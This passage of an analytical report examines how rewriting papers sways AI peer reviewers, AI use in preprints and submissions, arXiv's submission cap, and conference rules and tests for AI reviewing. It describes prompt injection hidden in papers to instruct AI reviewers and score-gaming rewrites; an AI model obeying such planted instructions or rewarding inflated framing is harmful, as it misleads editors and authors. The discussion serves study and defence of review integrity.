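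Real papers differ in quality, so the effect is smaller but doesn't disappear. GPT-5.5 gave the originals an average of 5.4. If two of its readings of the same paper have a correlation of 0.75, a paper that it first scored 3 should on average get

5.4 + 0.75 × (3 − 5.4) = 3.6

the second time, a gain of 0.6 points without any editing. In the experiment, the few papers that GPT-5.5 had first scored 3 or below gained about 0.7 points on average from the upward edits. The correlation of 0.75 is only an assumption, but it shows that luck could account for most of a gain of that size.

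Alternatively, weak papers may have more to gain from a rewrite. The human ratings provide a test, because an AI reviewer's chance errors cannot have affected them. The figures below are for a rewrite that increased all six features at once.

| Rating of the original | Grouped by AI rating | Grouped by human rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | +1.42 | +0.28 |
| 4–5 | +0.51 | +0.23 |
| 6–7 | +0.19 | +0.10 |
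| 8–10 | −0.88 | +0.20 |

If weak papers really benefited that much more, the gains in the right-hand column should also fall steeply, but they fall only slightly, and the last figure there comes from just three papers. The limits of the scale may also contribute, since the lowest possible score can only go up. Li, Wang and colleagues mention both explanations and treat the pattern as descriptive.

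This matters for experiments that test only rejected papers, but how much depends on who rejected them. A paper that was unlucky with human reviewers is only a little more likely to be unlucky with an AI reviewer, so most of the gain in AI score should be real. The risk of overstating the gain is greatest when the experimenter selects papers for their low AI scores and then measures the gain from those same scores. Kaneko's study of paraphrases and the revision test in *LLM-REVal* both selected papers by low AI scores. Experimenters could solve the problem by scoring the originals twice, using the first score for selection and the second as the baseline.

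Testing only rejected papers also misses the risk that good papers' ratings will fall. Under the standard instructions, playing up the evidence raised 36% of the ratings of 4 or 5 to at least 6, but 10% of the ratings of 6 or 7 fell below 6. Both figures include a lot of noise, since playing down the evidence also raised 17% of the lower group to at least 6. A paper just above the threshold could therefore fall below it when reviewed again, whatever the edit.

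### Combining and repeating the edits

A rewrite that made all six upward changes at once gained 0.38 points with Opus 4.8 as the editing model and 0.03 with GPT-5.5, compared with 0.96 if the separate gains had added up. Playing up the evidence alone gained more with both models, about 0.44 and 0.14 respectively.

The features overlap, which probably explains part of the shortfall. A sentence that stresses a paper's lead over its rivals also makes the work sound newer, so asking for both has less effect than the sum of the two separate effects. A model asked to make all six changes at once may also make each one less thoroughly.

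The large gap between the two editing models is harder to explain. Opus 4.8 also produced bigger differences between "up" and "down" versions when it changed one feature at a time, so it may edit more heavily. GPT-5.5 is the earliest of the GPT models that Liao and colleagues found adding unnecessary qualifications when asked to write for peer review. If it did the same here, it may have undone some of the boldness the instructions asked for, but this is speculation.

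As a reviewer, GPT-5.5 raised its scores more for Opus 4.8's upward edits (+0.17 on average under the standard instructions) than for its own (+0.09), so a preference for edits by related models does not explain the gap.

Repeating the combined rewrite helped a little. With Opus 4.8, a second pass increased the gain from 0.29 to 0.41 points under the standard instructions and from 0.46 to 0.62 under the strict ones. A third pass added almost nothing. GPT-5.5's gains were still only 0.08 and 0.15 after three passes. A second pass guided by a review did slightly worse on average than an unguided one.

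These gains are much smaller than the 1.21 points that Yang and colleagues achieved over several rounds. This experiment kept every version, which again suggests that discarding unsuccessful revisions matters a lot. However, the two experiments also differed in their papers, their models and how freely the models could edit.

Sonnet 5 was the main exception to the gains. Averaged over all 12 single edits, it scored the edited papers about 0.2 points lower than the originals, while the other four reviewers scored them about the same or slightly higher. Under the standard instructions, Sonnet 5's average rating fell by 0.31 when GPT-5.5 played up the evidence and by 0.44 when GPT-5.5 played it down. An author who edits a paper to raise its score, without knowing which AI model will review it, could easily lower the score instead.

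### Stricter review instructions

Telling the AI reviewer to be more demanding lowered the edited papers' ratings but changed their ranking little. The strict instructions required concrete evidence for high ratings and told the reviewer not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. Under these instructions, the edited papers' average rating fell from 6.30 to 4.93, and 95% of the papers got a lower average.

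The lower ratings were closer to those of ICLR's human reviewers. Under the standard instructions, all five AI reviewers rated the originals higher than the human reviewers did, by 0.4 to 2.9 points. Under the strict instructions, four of the five were within about half a point of the human ratings. The comparison is rough because the AI reviewers' scores fell on the levels of ICLR's older scale.

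Stricter reviewers were no harder to sway. This table shows the difference between the "up" and "down" versions under each set of instructions.

| Feature | Standard | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence emphasis | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Novelty | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Scope | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Contribution signposting | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Technical register | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Complexity of language | 0.04 | −0.02 |

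Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that strict instructions do not consistently strengthen or weaken the effect of rewriting. This makes the strict instructions look slightly better than they are, because it relies on the average change over all 12 edits. That average was close to zero under both sets of instructions, since the upward and downward edits largely cancel out. The differences in the table measure sensitivity more directly, and for evidence emphasis and novelty they grew under the strict instructions.

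Some of the growth may have occurred only because lower ratings gave the reviewers more room to raise their scores. Under the standard instructions, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite rated 98% of the originals 6 or higher, and its average of 7.7 left little room for improvement. The strict instructions lowered that average to 6.5. With GPT-5.5 as the editing model, Gemini's difference for evidence emphasis rose from 0.30 points to 1.11. The framing may also have influenced Gemini under the standard instructions, with its generous ratings hiding the effect.

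A general warning about presentation may be too vague, because a reviewer that mistakes bold framing for scientific merit will not recognize it as presentation. Asking for a specific check may work better, as it did when Yun and colleagues had models look for spin before rating a treatment. In peer review, the model could list a paper's main claims and find the result that supports each one before scoring the paper.

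## Preprints and submissions since AI writing tools spread

Authors have been using language models on their own papers since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Unlike experimenters, journals and archives rarely see both the original and the model-edited version of a paper, but they hold records of millions of papers from before and after ChatGPT's release.

### Two million preprints

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv (physics, mathematics, computer science and related fields), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities).

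To infer AI use, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared how often each word appeared in the originals and the rewrites. They then estimated what share of each later abstract matched the word frequencies of the rewrites, and counted a paper as AI-assisted if that share passed a threshold.

The researchers dated each author's adoption of AI to the first paper their detector flagged, and compared changes in adopters' monthly output with changes for similar authors who had not adopted it. The table gives the estimated rise in output, leaving out the core AI fields, which were growing quickly anyway. The researchers guessed authors' backgrounds from their names and institutions.

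| Authors | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36.2% | 52.9% | 59.8% |
| Asian names, institutions in Asia | 37.7% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Caucasian names, institutions in English-speaking countries | 23.7% | 40.0% | 46.2% |

Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that AI most helps authors who find it hardest to write in English. That is plausible, but the way they determine when an author started using AI would produce a rise in papers even if AI had no effect.

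Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, explain why. If the detector flags each paper with probability *p*, the chance that it flags at least one of *n* papers in a month is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each paper has a 20% chance of being flagged (*p* = 0.2), the chance that a month contains a flagged paper is 20% with one paper and 49% with three, so the method tends to date adoption to busy months. The baseline is the month before adoption, which by definition contains no flagged papers and is therefore quieter than usual. The later return to normal output then looks like a rise. If an author's papers arrive at random, later output will be 1/(1 − *p*) times the baseline, a false gain of 25% in this example.

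Renault and colleagues rebuilt the arXiv analysis and found an average rise in output of about 43%. They then replaced the AI detector with a rule that flagged any abstract containing the word "data", "paper" or "find", and got about 45%. Flagging papers at random gave about 35%. AI may still have raised output, but this method cannot show whether it did.

The comparison between groups of authors has the same weakness. The false gain grows with *p*, so a group whose papers the detector flags more often will appear to benefit more. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models reshape the language of science*, found that the wording of abstracts has recently changed most among scholars working where English is not the native language, so the detector probably does flag their papers more often.

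### Complex prose and publication

The study's other main finding compares papers rather than months, so this criticism doesn't affect it. Kusumegi and colleagues measured how hard each text was to read with the Flesch Reading Ease score, which is

206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word).

A low score means a difficult text. The researchers reversed the sign and called the result writing complexity. The score depends heavily on word length. Adding a syllable to every fifth word lowers the score by about 17 points, as much as adding 17 words to every sentence.

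For preprints posted since the start of 2023, they measured quality by whether a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published the paper by June 2024. As a check, they also used the reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024.

The writing in the AI-assisted papers was more complex in all four collections. More complex writing was associated with a better chance of publication and higher review scores among papers with no detected AI use, but with a worse chance and lower scores among AI-assisted papers. This reversal remained after the researchers controlled for field and month of posting, and they found the same pattern for promotional language.

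They conclude that complex AI-written language often disguises weak research. But they measure quality by the judgements of reviewers and editors. If reviewers and editors gave lower scores to AI-assisted papers with elaborate prose, the prose did not, on average, hide the papers' weaknesses from them. It could still mislead somebody who only skims the abstract.

The reversal may also reflect how much of each paper a model wrote. Asking a model for a few corrections makes an abstract slightly more complex, while having it write everything probably makes the abstract much more complex. If people who rely on AI that heavily tend to have weaker papers, more complex writing will go with lower quality among AI-assisted papers, whatever readers think of the prose.

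It is also doubtful that complexity helped the human-written papers. In the economics trial by Feld, Lines and Ross, editors made papers slightly easier to read and the ratings went up, yet Kusumegi and colleagues cite the trial as earlier evidence that complex writing is associated with merit. Papers with complex prose may have been published more often because more technical research needs longer words.

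### When polish costs nothing

Suppose an editor receives 100 papers, 20 strong and 80 weak, and has enough reviewers for 40. Good prose takes effort, and careful researchers tend to write carefully, so 16 of the strong papers are well written but only 24 of the weak ones are. Then every author gets a language model that writes well.

| Papers | Strong | Weak | Share that are strong |
|---|---|---|---|
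| Well written, before | 16 | 24 | 40% |
| Badly written, before | 4 | 56 | 7% |
| Well written, after | 20 | 80 | 20% |

Before the change, the editor could send out the 40 well-written papers for review and catch 16 of the 20 strong ones. Afterwards the research is just as good, but all 100 papers are well written, so choosing 40 by their prose is the same as choosing at random and catches only 8 strong papers on average.

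Good prose used to appear in 80% of strong papers and 30% of weak ones, so seeing it raised the chance that a paper was strong from 1 in 5 to 2 in 5. When good prose is equally common in both groups, the chance stays at 1 in 5.

Easier writing can also lead to more submissions. If authors submit another 40 weak papers, an editor who still sends out 40 for review will catch about 6 strong ones. To catch 16 again, the editor would need to send out 112.

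An editor could use a reversal like the one Kusumegi and colleagues found, in which elaborate prose is more common in weak papers. If it appeared in 4 of 20 strong papers and 40 of 80 weak ones, only 9% of the papers with elaborate prose would be strong, against 29% of the others. The style would stop being a useful warning as soon as authors learned to ask their models for plain English.

Editors who can no longer screen papers by the quality of their prose have to read more of them closely or find another shortcut. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely on authors' reputation and institution, which would hurt the newcomers and second-language authors whom AI was supposed to help.

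### One journal's submissions

*Organization Science*, a management journal, has published data on its own submissions, including rejected ones. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used Pangram's AI detector to score the abstracts of 6,957 papers submitted between January 2021 and February 2026. The journal received 42% more submissions in 2024 and 2025 than in 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT was already available in 2023, so the full rise may have been larger.

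The table covers papers submitted after ChatGPT's release. In a desk rejection, the editor rejects the paper without sending it to reviewers. An invitation to revise is usually the first step towards acceptance.

| AI score of the abstract | Papers | Desk-rejected | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
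| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

The editorial reports that the desk rejection rate was nearly 30 percentage points higher for submissions scoring above 30% than for those scoring below. But its counts give rates of 62% and 43%, a difference of 19 points.

The last column makes the most heavily AI-written papers look somewhat worse than it should. Of the 144 that went to reviewers, 46 (32%) had neither a rejection nor an invitation to revise, probably because they were recent and still under review. In the lowest group, that share was 6%. Among papers with a recorded outcome after review, reviewers and editors invited revisions of 15% in the highest group and 23% in the lowest. Most of the gap between the groups therefore comes from desk rejections.

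These editors could evidently still screen out weak submissions. Gartenberg and colleagues think it unlikely that the editors recognised the writing as AI-generated, and believe they were responding to the quality of the work, though nobody tested this. Maintaining the screening took more editors, with the number of deputy editors, who screen submissions first, rising from six to eleven and the number of active senior editors from about 30 to 60.

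The journal also used the Flesch score, but it treated harder prose as worse writing, while Kusumegi and colleagues treat it as more complex writing. Submissions with easier abstracts were slightly less likely to be desk-rejected. Even among papers with little or no AI writing, those that survived were marginally easier to read than the average submission. The preprint study found the opposite for human-written papers. Whether difficult prose goes with good research may depend on the field.

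AI-written abstracts were harder to read by most measures, with more jargon and more nouns made from verbs. They also contained fewer hedges and fewer passives, though the journal did not check whether the results justified using fewer hedges.

Authors at institutions outside the main English-speaking countries have the most obvious reason to use AI for their English. Papers with no author working in one of the main English-speaking countries were about 32 percentage points more likely to be desk rejected, and using AI did not reduce this gap.

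Gartenberg and colleagues also compared papers by the same author with high and low AI scores. In this comparison, the link between AI writing and rejection was no longer statistically significant, which suggests that much of the link comes from differences between authors who use AI heavily and those who don't. But the comparison depends on the smaller number of authors who submitted more than once, so it doesn't prove that AI writing is harmless.

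### Review scores, citations and grants

At ICLR, papers with detected AI writing also receive lower ratings. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* found that in 2024 and 2025, reviews without detected AI use gave these papers an average rating of 4.15, against 5.12 for other papers. Their presentation scores, out of 4, were also lower, at 2.30 against 2.61. If AI had mainly improved the prose of otherwise typical papers, the benefit should have appeared in the presentation scores.

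Reviews with signs of AI use gave higher scores to both kinds of paper, especially the AI-assisted ones, which they rated 4.78. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* attributes the larger difference for AI-assisted papers to leniency towards weaker papers of every kind, a disproportionate number of which are AI-assisted, rather than to favouritism.

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, classified 69,209 articles in health informatics and found no consistent citation advantage or disadvantage for the AI-assisted ones over fixed periods after publication. The AI-assisted articles appeared in journals with a higher average impact factor. These findings don't contradict the more negative results from ICLR and *Organization Science*, because all of these articles had been published. If journals reject most of the weak AI-assisted papers, those they publish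 may well be about as good as other articles.

*LLM Signals in Funded Grants* (Naser, 2026) measured how often 221,425 abstracts of funded projects used words that language models overuse. After ChatGPT's release, the frequency of these words rose by 52% at the US National Science Foundation, 27% at the US National Institutes of Health and 54% at UK Research and Innovation. Sentences and abstracts stayed about the same length, so the change was in word choice. Naser had no data on rejected applications, so the figures don't show whether applicants with AI-style abstracts win grants more often than others. Naser also cites an analysis of 1.17 million engineering papers that linked AI-assisted writing to more citations, so the evidence on citations is mixed.

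### Who uses AI, and for what

These comparisons all depend on detectors, which miss many users. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* cites a survey in which 81% of researchers used language models somewhere in their work, but its method flagged only 3.3% of papers at the latest ICLR it covered. Many of those researchers may use AI only for code or searches, but the papers it classifies as human-written must still include many that a model polished.

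The errors probably aren't random either. Authors who ask for small corrections, or who rewrite the model's text in their own words, are the least likely to be flagged. The flagged group will therefore contain the heaviest and least careful users, and if careful use improves papers, most of the improvement will be credited to the "human" group. The papers at *Organization Science* with scores of 15% to 30% did at least as well as those with lower scores.

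Detectors based on word counts also go out of date. Naser found that the telltale words had become less common at two of the three funders by 2026 and were still increasing at the third. Applicants to the first two may be using AI less, but newer models may also overuse different words, and writers may have learned to delete the telltale ones.

Liang et al. (2025) estimated that AI-modified text was more common in shorter papers, in crowded research areas and in papers whose first authors frequently post preprints. Any of these factors could affect a paper's reception regardless of its prose. Comparing authors who use AI with those who don't will also get harder as the second group shrinks. One analysis from August 2026 is titled *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*.

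The most important gap for judging presentation-only edits is that a detector gives similar scores to a finished paper that a model rewrote and a paper that a model wrote from scratch. The experiments tried to hold the evidence fixed, but field data compare papers that differ in both evidence and prose. Low ratings for AI-assisted papers could therefore come from either, and could occur even if a model's edits raised the rating of every paper it edited.

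At least some researchers used AI for much more than editing. Gartenberg and colleagues checked 230 full manuscripts and found that those with heavily AI-written abstracts also had high AI scores in every other section, including the methods and results. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) reports that citations of papers that don't exist began their steepest rise in mid-2024, more than a year after researchers took up AI for writing, and that they are more common in papers with more detected AI use. Correcting the English doesn't require adding references, so the invented ones probably come from researchers who let a model search the literature or write whole passages.

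### arXiv limits submissions

Archives have to handle all these papers, whatever the model's part in them. Monthly submissions to arXiv roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then roughly doubled again in two, to 40,363 in September 2026. That month's submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for arXiv's staff and volunteer moderators. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) announced that arXiv was responding by limiting how many papers one person can submit, and called the limit a stopgap while the archive works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

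Since 1 October 2026, each submitter may send arXiv up to two papers a month, and rejected papers count toward the limit. 闻乐 (2026), a writer for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that arXiv complained of thin papers with a narrow scope and of "salami papers", which split one study into several papers. Submissions in arXiv's artificial intelligence category had grown more than sixfold in two years, while those in other categories had roughly doubled.

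In November 2025, the social science archive SocArXiv stopped accepting most papers about AI for around three months, partly to relieve its moderators, as its director, Cohen (2026), explains.

Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received a record 42,152 papers in October, the first month of its limit on how many papers one person can submit. One month's total doesn't show how many would have arrived without the limit. The limit is also easy to get around because it applies only to the person who submits, and the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to have different co-authors take turns submitting.

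Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit makes the pace of published science depend on the free time of volunteer moderators, and that researchers who work quickly with AI are still doing human science. The limit does treat a good third paper the same as a bad one. But moderators can apply it without judging the prose or guessing whether a model wrote it, and it makes splitting a study into several papers less attractive. An author who reports a study in one paper loses nothing, while one who splits it into four has to submit them over two months or find a co-author to submit the rest.

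## What conferences allow and how they can check

arXiv can limit submissions without judging any of them. A conference has to judge them, so its organisers need rules on which edits authors may make, and some way to tell when an edit has misled a reviewer. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is a useful case, because its 2026 organisers set separate AI rules for authors and reviewers and then measured how well reviewers kept to theirs.

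### ICML's rules in 2026

ICML's call for papers, which Baumann and colleagues quote, allows authors to use language models "to assist in writing or research". It bans prompt injection, which means putting instructions for an AI reviewer in the paper, usually where a person won't see them. Organisers reject any paper in which they find it.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes two policies, one of which applied to each reviewer. The conservative policy banned language models altogether. The permissive policy let reviewers use a model to understand a paper and to polish their own text, but not to assess the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses or draft the review. Authors could insist on the conservative policy if they were willing to review under it themselves, and they did so for 29% of main-track papers.

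The rules barred all reviewers from letting a model judge a submission, so rewriting a paper to get a better judgment from a model should have had no effect. But in a voluntary survey after the conference, 22.5% of reviewers under the conservative policy admitted using a model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one banned use.

The organisers caught some of these reviewers by adding hidden text of their own to the PDFs, so that a model given the file would leave traces in its review. They flagged about 1% of all reviews this way and rejected 497 papers submitted by reviewers who had broken the rules. This method works only if the reviewer gives a model the marked file, so it would miss someone who pasted in the abstract and asked for a verdict.

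The organisers also assigned the policy at random for some papers and reviewers. The choice of policy made almost no difference to acceptance rates (27.0% and 26.5%) or average scores (3.31 and 3.32). Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer, and area chairs rated them very slightly better.

This result is reassuring about the average paper but provides little evidence about rewritten ones. If only a few authors had tuned their papers to AI reviewers, even a large gain for each would barely have moved the average. Many reviewers also ignored their policy, so the trial compares the two policies rather than reviewing with and without a model.

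### Why a visible rewrite breaks no such rule

Hidden instructions are easy to ban because they have no honest purpose and organisers can find them by inspecting the file. A rewritten introduction is harder to ban, since everyone can read it, a human reviewer can dispute it, and the author could have written the same sentences unaided. Paper laundering differs from ordinary editing in that it aims to raise an AI score and lacks a human check, but organisers can't see either difference in the PDF.

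Baumann and colleagues point out that laundering a paper broke no conference policy in force when they wrote, and that authors can openly acknowledge using AI to improve the writing. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), the Oxford-led team that rewrote only abstracts, similarly warn in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* that such rewrites are hard to detect or punish because they look like ordinary scientific editing.

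Requiring authors to disclose their use of AI wouldn't help much. An author could truthfully write "We used a language model to improve the writing" whether the model fixed commas or exaggerated every claim of novelty. Reviewers would learn something useful only if the disclosure listed the changed claims or came with the earlier draft.

Invented results are a different matter, because authors are responsible for everything they submit.

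### What a ban on AI editing would cost

A ban on rewriting with language models would most hurt scientists who write in a second language. The consultancy in the economics trial charged 250 New Zealand dollars per paper, while an automated rewrite in the laundering experiment cost about 25 US cents. If conferences banned language models but not consultancies, only authors who could afford a consultancy could still buy better prose.

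It is less certain that AI editing makes the outcome fairer. At *Organization Science*, using AI did not narrow the gap in desk rejections between papers from the main English-speaking countries and papers from elsewhere, though much of that gap may have nothing to do with language. The direct evidence that reviewers rate the science lower because of non-standard English is also inconclusive. The cost argument doesn't depend on either question, because authors who write in a second language have to get their English up to standard anyway, and a model is the cheapest help available.

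In August 2026, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that accepts papers mainly on whether the evidence supports the claims, put more emphasis on clear writing in its acceptance criteria. Its editors complained that current AI prose tends to be roundabout and full of jargon, according to *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Researchers therefore have a reason to edit carefully with a model and to avoid having it write the whole paper.

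### Where a rule could draw the line

The simplest rule is to limit the use of AI. In 2026, the NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results, required humans to substantially write each paper and allowed AI only for polishing and similar edits. A full rewrite by a model could well break this rule, so the track is an exception to the general permissiveness that Baumann and colleagues describe. Pangram's detector scored 273 of the track's 971 submissions as 100% AI.

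However, NeurIPS found that the detector's results depended heavily on its settings. Changing the size of the chunks in which it analysed the text cut the share of papers scoring at least 90% from 42.7% to 12.7%, 机器之心 reports. An organiser can't fairly reject a paper based on a score that changes this much with a setting.

A rule against AI text would exclude accurate papers that a model had polished, while still allowing exaggerated papers written by people. Editors still have reason to want a quick rule, because they may have to reject many submissions. Reiter (2026), in *desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity*, lists "LLM-written" among the grounds for rejecting a paper without review, and reports that *TACL*, a computational linguistics journal, desk-rejects two-thirds of its submissions in some months.

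A rule could instead allow some kinds of edit, such as grammar corrections, and prohibit others, such as reframing. This fits the experiments better, because novelty claims and emphasis on the evidence changed AI ratings far more than sentence style did. It is harder to apply, because either kind of edit can change how accurate a paper is. Reframing the invented image study to say that nobody had tried its weighting on images would make it more accurate, while a grammar correction that changed "1.2 points" to "1.2%" would introduce an error.

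Organisers also see only the finished paper. They could ask some authors for the draft from before the edit and compare the claims in the two versions, but an author who wrote with a model from the start would have no such draft.

The third option is to hold authors responsible for every claim, whether a person or a model wrote it. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who heads arXiv's computer science section, announced that arXiv would bar all of a paper's authors for a year if the paper contains clear proof that they did not check a model's output, such as invented references or leftover chatbot remarks. After that year, arXiv accepts their papers only after a peer-reviewed venue has accepted them.

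This seems the best of the three. It doesn't need a detector, and it leaves a second-language author who checks the edited text free to use any tool. But arXiv's version punishes only obvious carelessness. An author could check an inflated introduction, like it, submit it and still mislead readers. To prevent that, a venue has to ask whether the author can point to a result that supports each claim.

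### Asking the authors

In August 2026 Nihar Shah, one of TMLR's editors-in-chief, picked ten papers that were due for desk rejection and invited their authors to discuss them. TMLR reports in its summary of the trial that most could not answer basic or technical questions about their work. 机器之心 covers the trial in more detail.

One team withdrew its paper, another author was too busy to talk, and a third did not turn up. Shah met the other seven papers' authors, who ranged from undergraduates to faculty members.

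| Result of the meeting | Papers |
|---|---|
| Answered every question | 1 |
| Explained the main idea but struggled with technical details | 3 |
| Could not answer basic questions | 3 |

Each of the three papers in the last row had a single author. Two of those authors seemed to understand almost nothing in their papers, and the third could not find where the paper supported several key results claimed in its abstract. For two papers, authors who had failed basic questions later emailed answers, which Pangram's detector labelled 100% AI.

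TMLR rejected all ten papers. The author who had answered every question had still made a major error in one of the main conclusions, and could resubmit after correcting it or narrowing the claim. So an author can understand a paper well and still claim too much, and an interview that tests only understanding would not reveal that.

The trial doesn't show how common such authors are, because Shah chose the papers informally from those that editors already thought poor, and partly wanted to find out whether the editors were right to reject them. It also doesn't show that AI caused the problem, since people could put their names on papers they didn't understand long before ChatGPT. Shah spent 20 to 25 hours on eight papers.

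TMLR therefore plans to automate the interviews. Its *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026) announces that from January 2027, for some papers, authors will have to take one before full review. The system, greCAPTCHA, writes questions based on the paper and each author's statement of what they contributed. For example, it asks authors to explain a design choice that the paper doesn't justify, or to name conditions under which the method would fail.

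Shah and three colleagues tested greCAPTCHA on 31 researchers, who answered questions about one of their own papers and one they had never seen. The scores distinguished the researchers' own papers from the unfamiliar ones with an AUC of 0.90 (guessing would give 0.5). Multiple-choice questions barely helped to tell them apart, because people could find the answers by searching the PDF. One participant had a model explain the unfamiliar paper from start to finish beforehand and still scored 1.3 on it, compared with 51 on their own paper.

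The lowest error rate was about 20%, so the system might fail one genuine author in five. Suppose TMLR tests 100 authors, 80 of whom know their papers well. If the test fails a fifth of those 80 and all of the other 20, it will fail 36 people, 16 of them unfairly. Real cases may also be harder to tell apart than those in the experiment, because someone who has worked on a paper with a model for weeks will know the paper better than a stranger does.

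Participants also worried that the test partly measures English skills and typing speed, which would be unfair to second-language authors and disabled researchers. A rule based on accountability lets second-language authors use a model for their English, but enforcing it with this test would still test them on their English. Letting authors answer in their own language, which a model could then translate, might reduce the problem.

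### Matching claims to evidence

A reviewer or a program can also check each claim against the result that is supposed to support it. In the invented image study, the results would support the average gain in the phrase "a consistent gain of 1.2 points", but not the word "consistent".

Language models do not yet find problems in papers reliably. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which introduces a family of open models, includes a test on 200 papers with 717 known problems. On average, the 11 models tested found 50% of the problems in formal results, such as theorems, but only 35% of the overclaims in the prose. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, found every problem in only 46% of the papers. Of the 131 overclaims, there were 21 that no model found. Combining the findings of all 11 models would therefore have caught 84% of the overclaims, but it would also have combined the models' false alarms.

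AI reviews can also make it seem that something was checked when it wasn't. *When Figures Disagree with Text* (2026) examines AI reviews of 31 manuscripts in which a figure contradicted the text. About 61% of the reviews mentioned the flawed figure, but only 3% identified the contradiction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 37 of the 47 reviews that identified it, and the other five models did so in fewer than 1% of their reviews. An editor shouldn't assume that a model compared a figure with the text just because its review discusses the figure fluently.

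Some problems can't be detected from the paper alone. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an experiment by Luo and colleagues on hidden flaws in the methods of AI research systems. Auditors who had only the manuscript were right 53.7% of the time, little better than guessing, while those who also had files from the research process were right 81.5% of the time. Such files would expose an invented ablation study, because they would contain no record of anyone running it. They help less when an edit oversells a true result, because the paper usually contains both the result and the exaggerated description.

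### Better reviews that still miss flaws

Two studies from October 2026 seem to disagree about whether AI reviewers are ready for this work because they measured different things. King and Worthington found that AI reviews were better than those of well-paid experts. *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (2026) reports that models missed many errors planted in published articles.

| | King and Worthington | *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* |
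|---|---|---|
| Papers | 124 drafts, not yet submitted to journals | 200 articles published in 2026 by 20 journals |
| AI reviewers | Claude Opus 4.8 | Four models, two of them open |
| Test | Compare an AI review with an expert's review of the same paper | Plant one flaw in each article |
| Question | Which review is better? | Does the model catch the flaw? |
| Result | Former editors chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements | Models caught 17.0% to 60.5% of the flaws |

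King and Worthington took their papers from a Harvard service that pays outside experts to give faculty members detailed, constructive comments on drafts. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their expert review as high or very high quality, so the AI was being compared with strong reviews. The main judge was GPT-5.5, which compared each pair of reviews in both orders. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that when GPT-5.5 also read the manuscripts in a later check, it preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs.

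There are fewer human judgements. Three former journal editors compared the same ten pairs of reviews without knowing that a model had written one review in each pair. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that they preferred the model's review in 26 of 30 comparisons, a clear preference but from only ten papers. King and Worthington did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers, and Turner stresses that the results don't cover peer review's other job of helping editors decide what to publish.

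In the study of planted flaws, 75.6% of 800 AI reviews recommended major revision or rejection, and the rate for individual models ranged from 17.5% to 100%. The study counts these recommendations as mistakes because the articles had already passed peer review. That is only partly fair, since published articles can have serious flaws. But a model that recommends major revision or rejection for every article doesn't help an editor choose between them.

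Both results can be true, because a review can give plenty of good advice and still miss a particular flaw. Human reviewers miss planted flaws too. Kim and colleagues describe an earlier experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 reviews identified an inserted error.

Detection rates also depend on how subtle the errors are. The first errors that *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted in psychology papers were so easy to spot that models found nearly all of them. Making the errors harder required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. The benchmark has 100 errors, ten in each of ten papers, and some are quite subtle. On machine-learning papers in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), detection rates ranged from under 3% for two open models built for reviewing to 73% for Claude Code with structured instructions. The 17.0% to 60.5% range describes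 four models on one set of flaws, so an editor shouldn't expect it to hold for other models or errors.

Neither October study tested whether rewriting a paper can sway an AI reviewer. That test would require showing the reviewer two versions of a paper that present the same evidence differently. King and Worthington gave the reviewers only one version of each paper, though they rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to check that the judge wasn't just rewarding that style. The study of planted flaws changed the science and left most of the presentation alone.

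*Beyond Imitation* (2026) presents a review system that is good at detecting contradictions inserted into conference papers, but reports that the system remains vulnerable to deliberate manipulation.

### Testing an AI reviewer before using it

A venue can test whether rewriting affects its AI reviews by taking old submissions and comparing the reviews of the original and rewritten versions. Li and colleagues recommend systematic testing of this kind before anyone relies on AI reviews for important decisions. They collected eight reviews of each version, which is a reasonable practice to follow.

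Suppose a conference takes 100 papers and prepares two edited versions of each, one with only the grammar corrected and one with stronger framing. Eight AI reviews of each version, including the original, would make 2,400 reviews. AAAI paid less than a dollar per AI review, so these would cost under $2,400. If a reviewer's ratings of one paper have a standard deviation of 1.24 points, and the true effect of the framing varies between papers with a standard deviation of 1 point, the average difference between two versions would have a standard error of about 0.12 points. An average gain of 0.3 points would be easy to detect.

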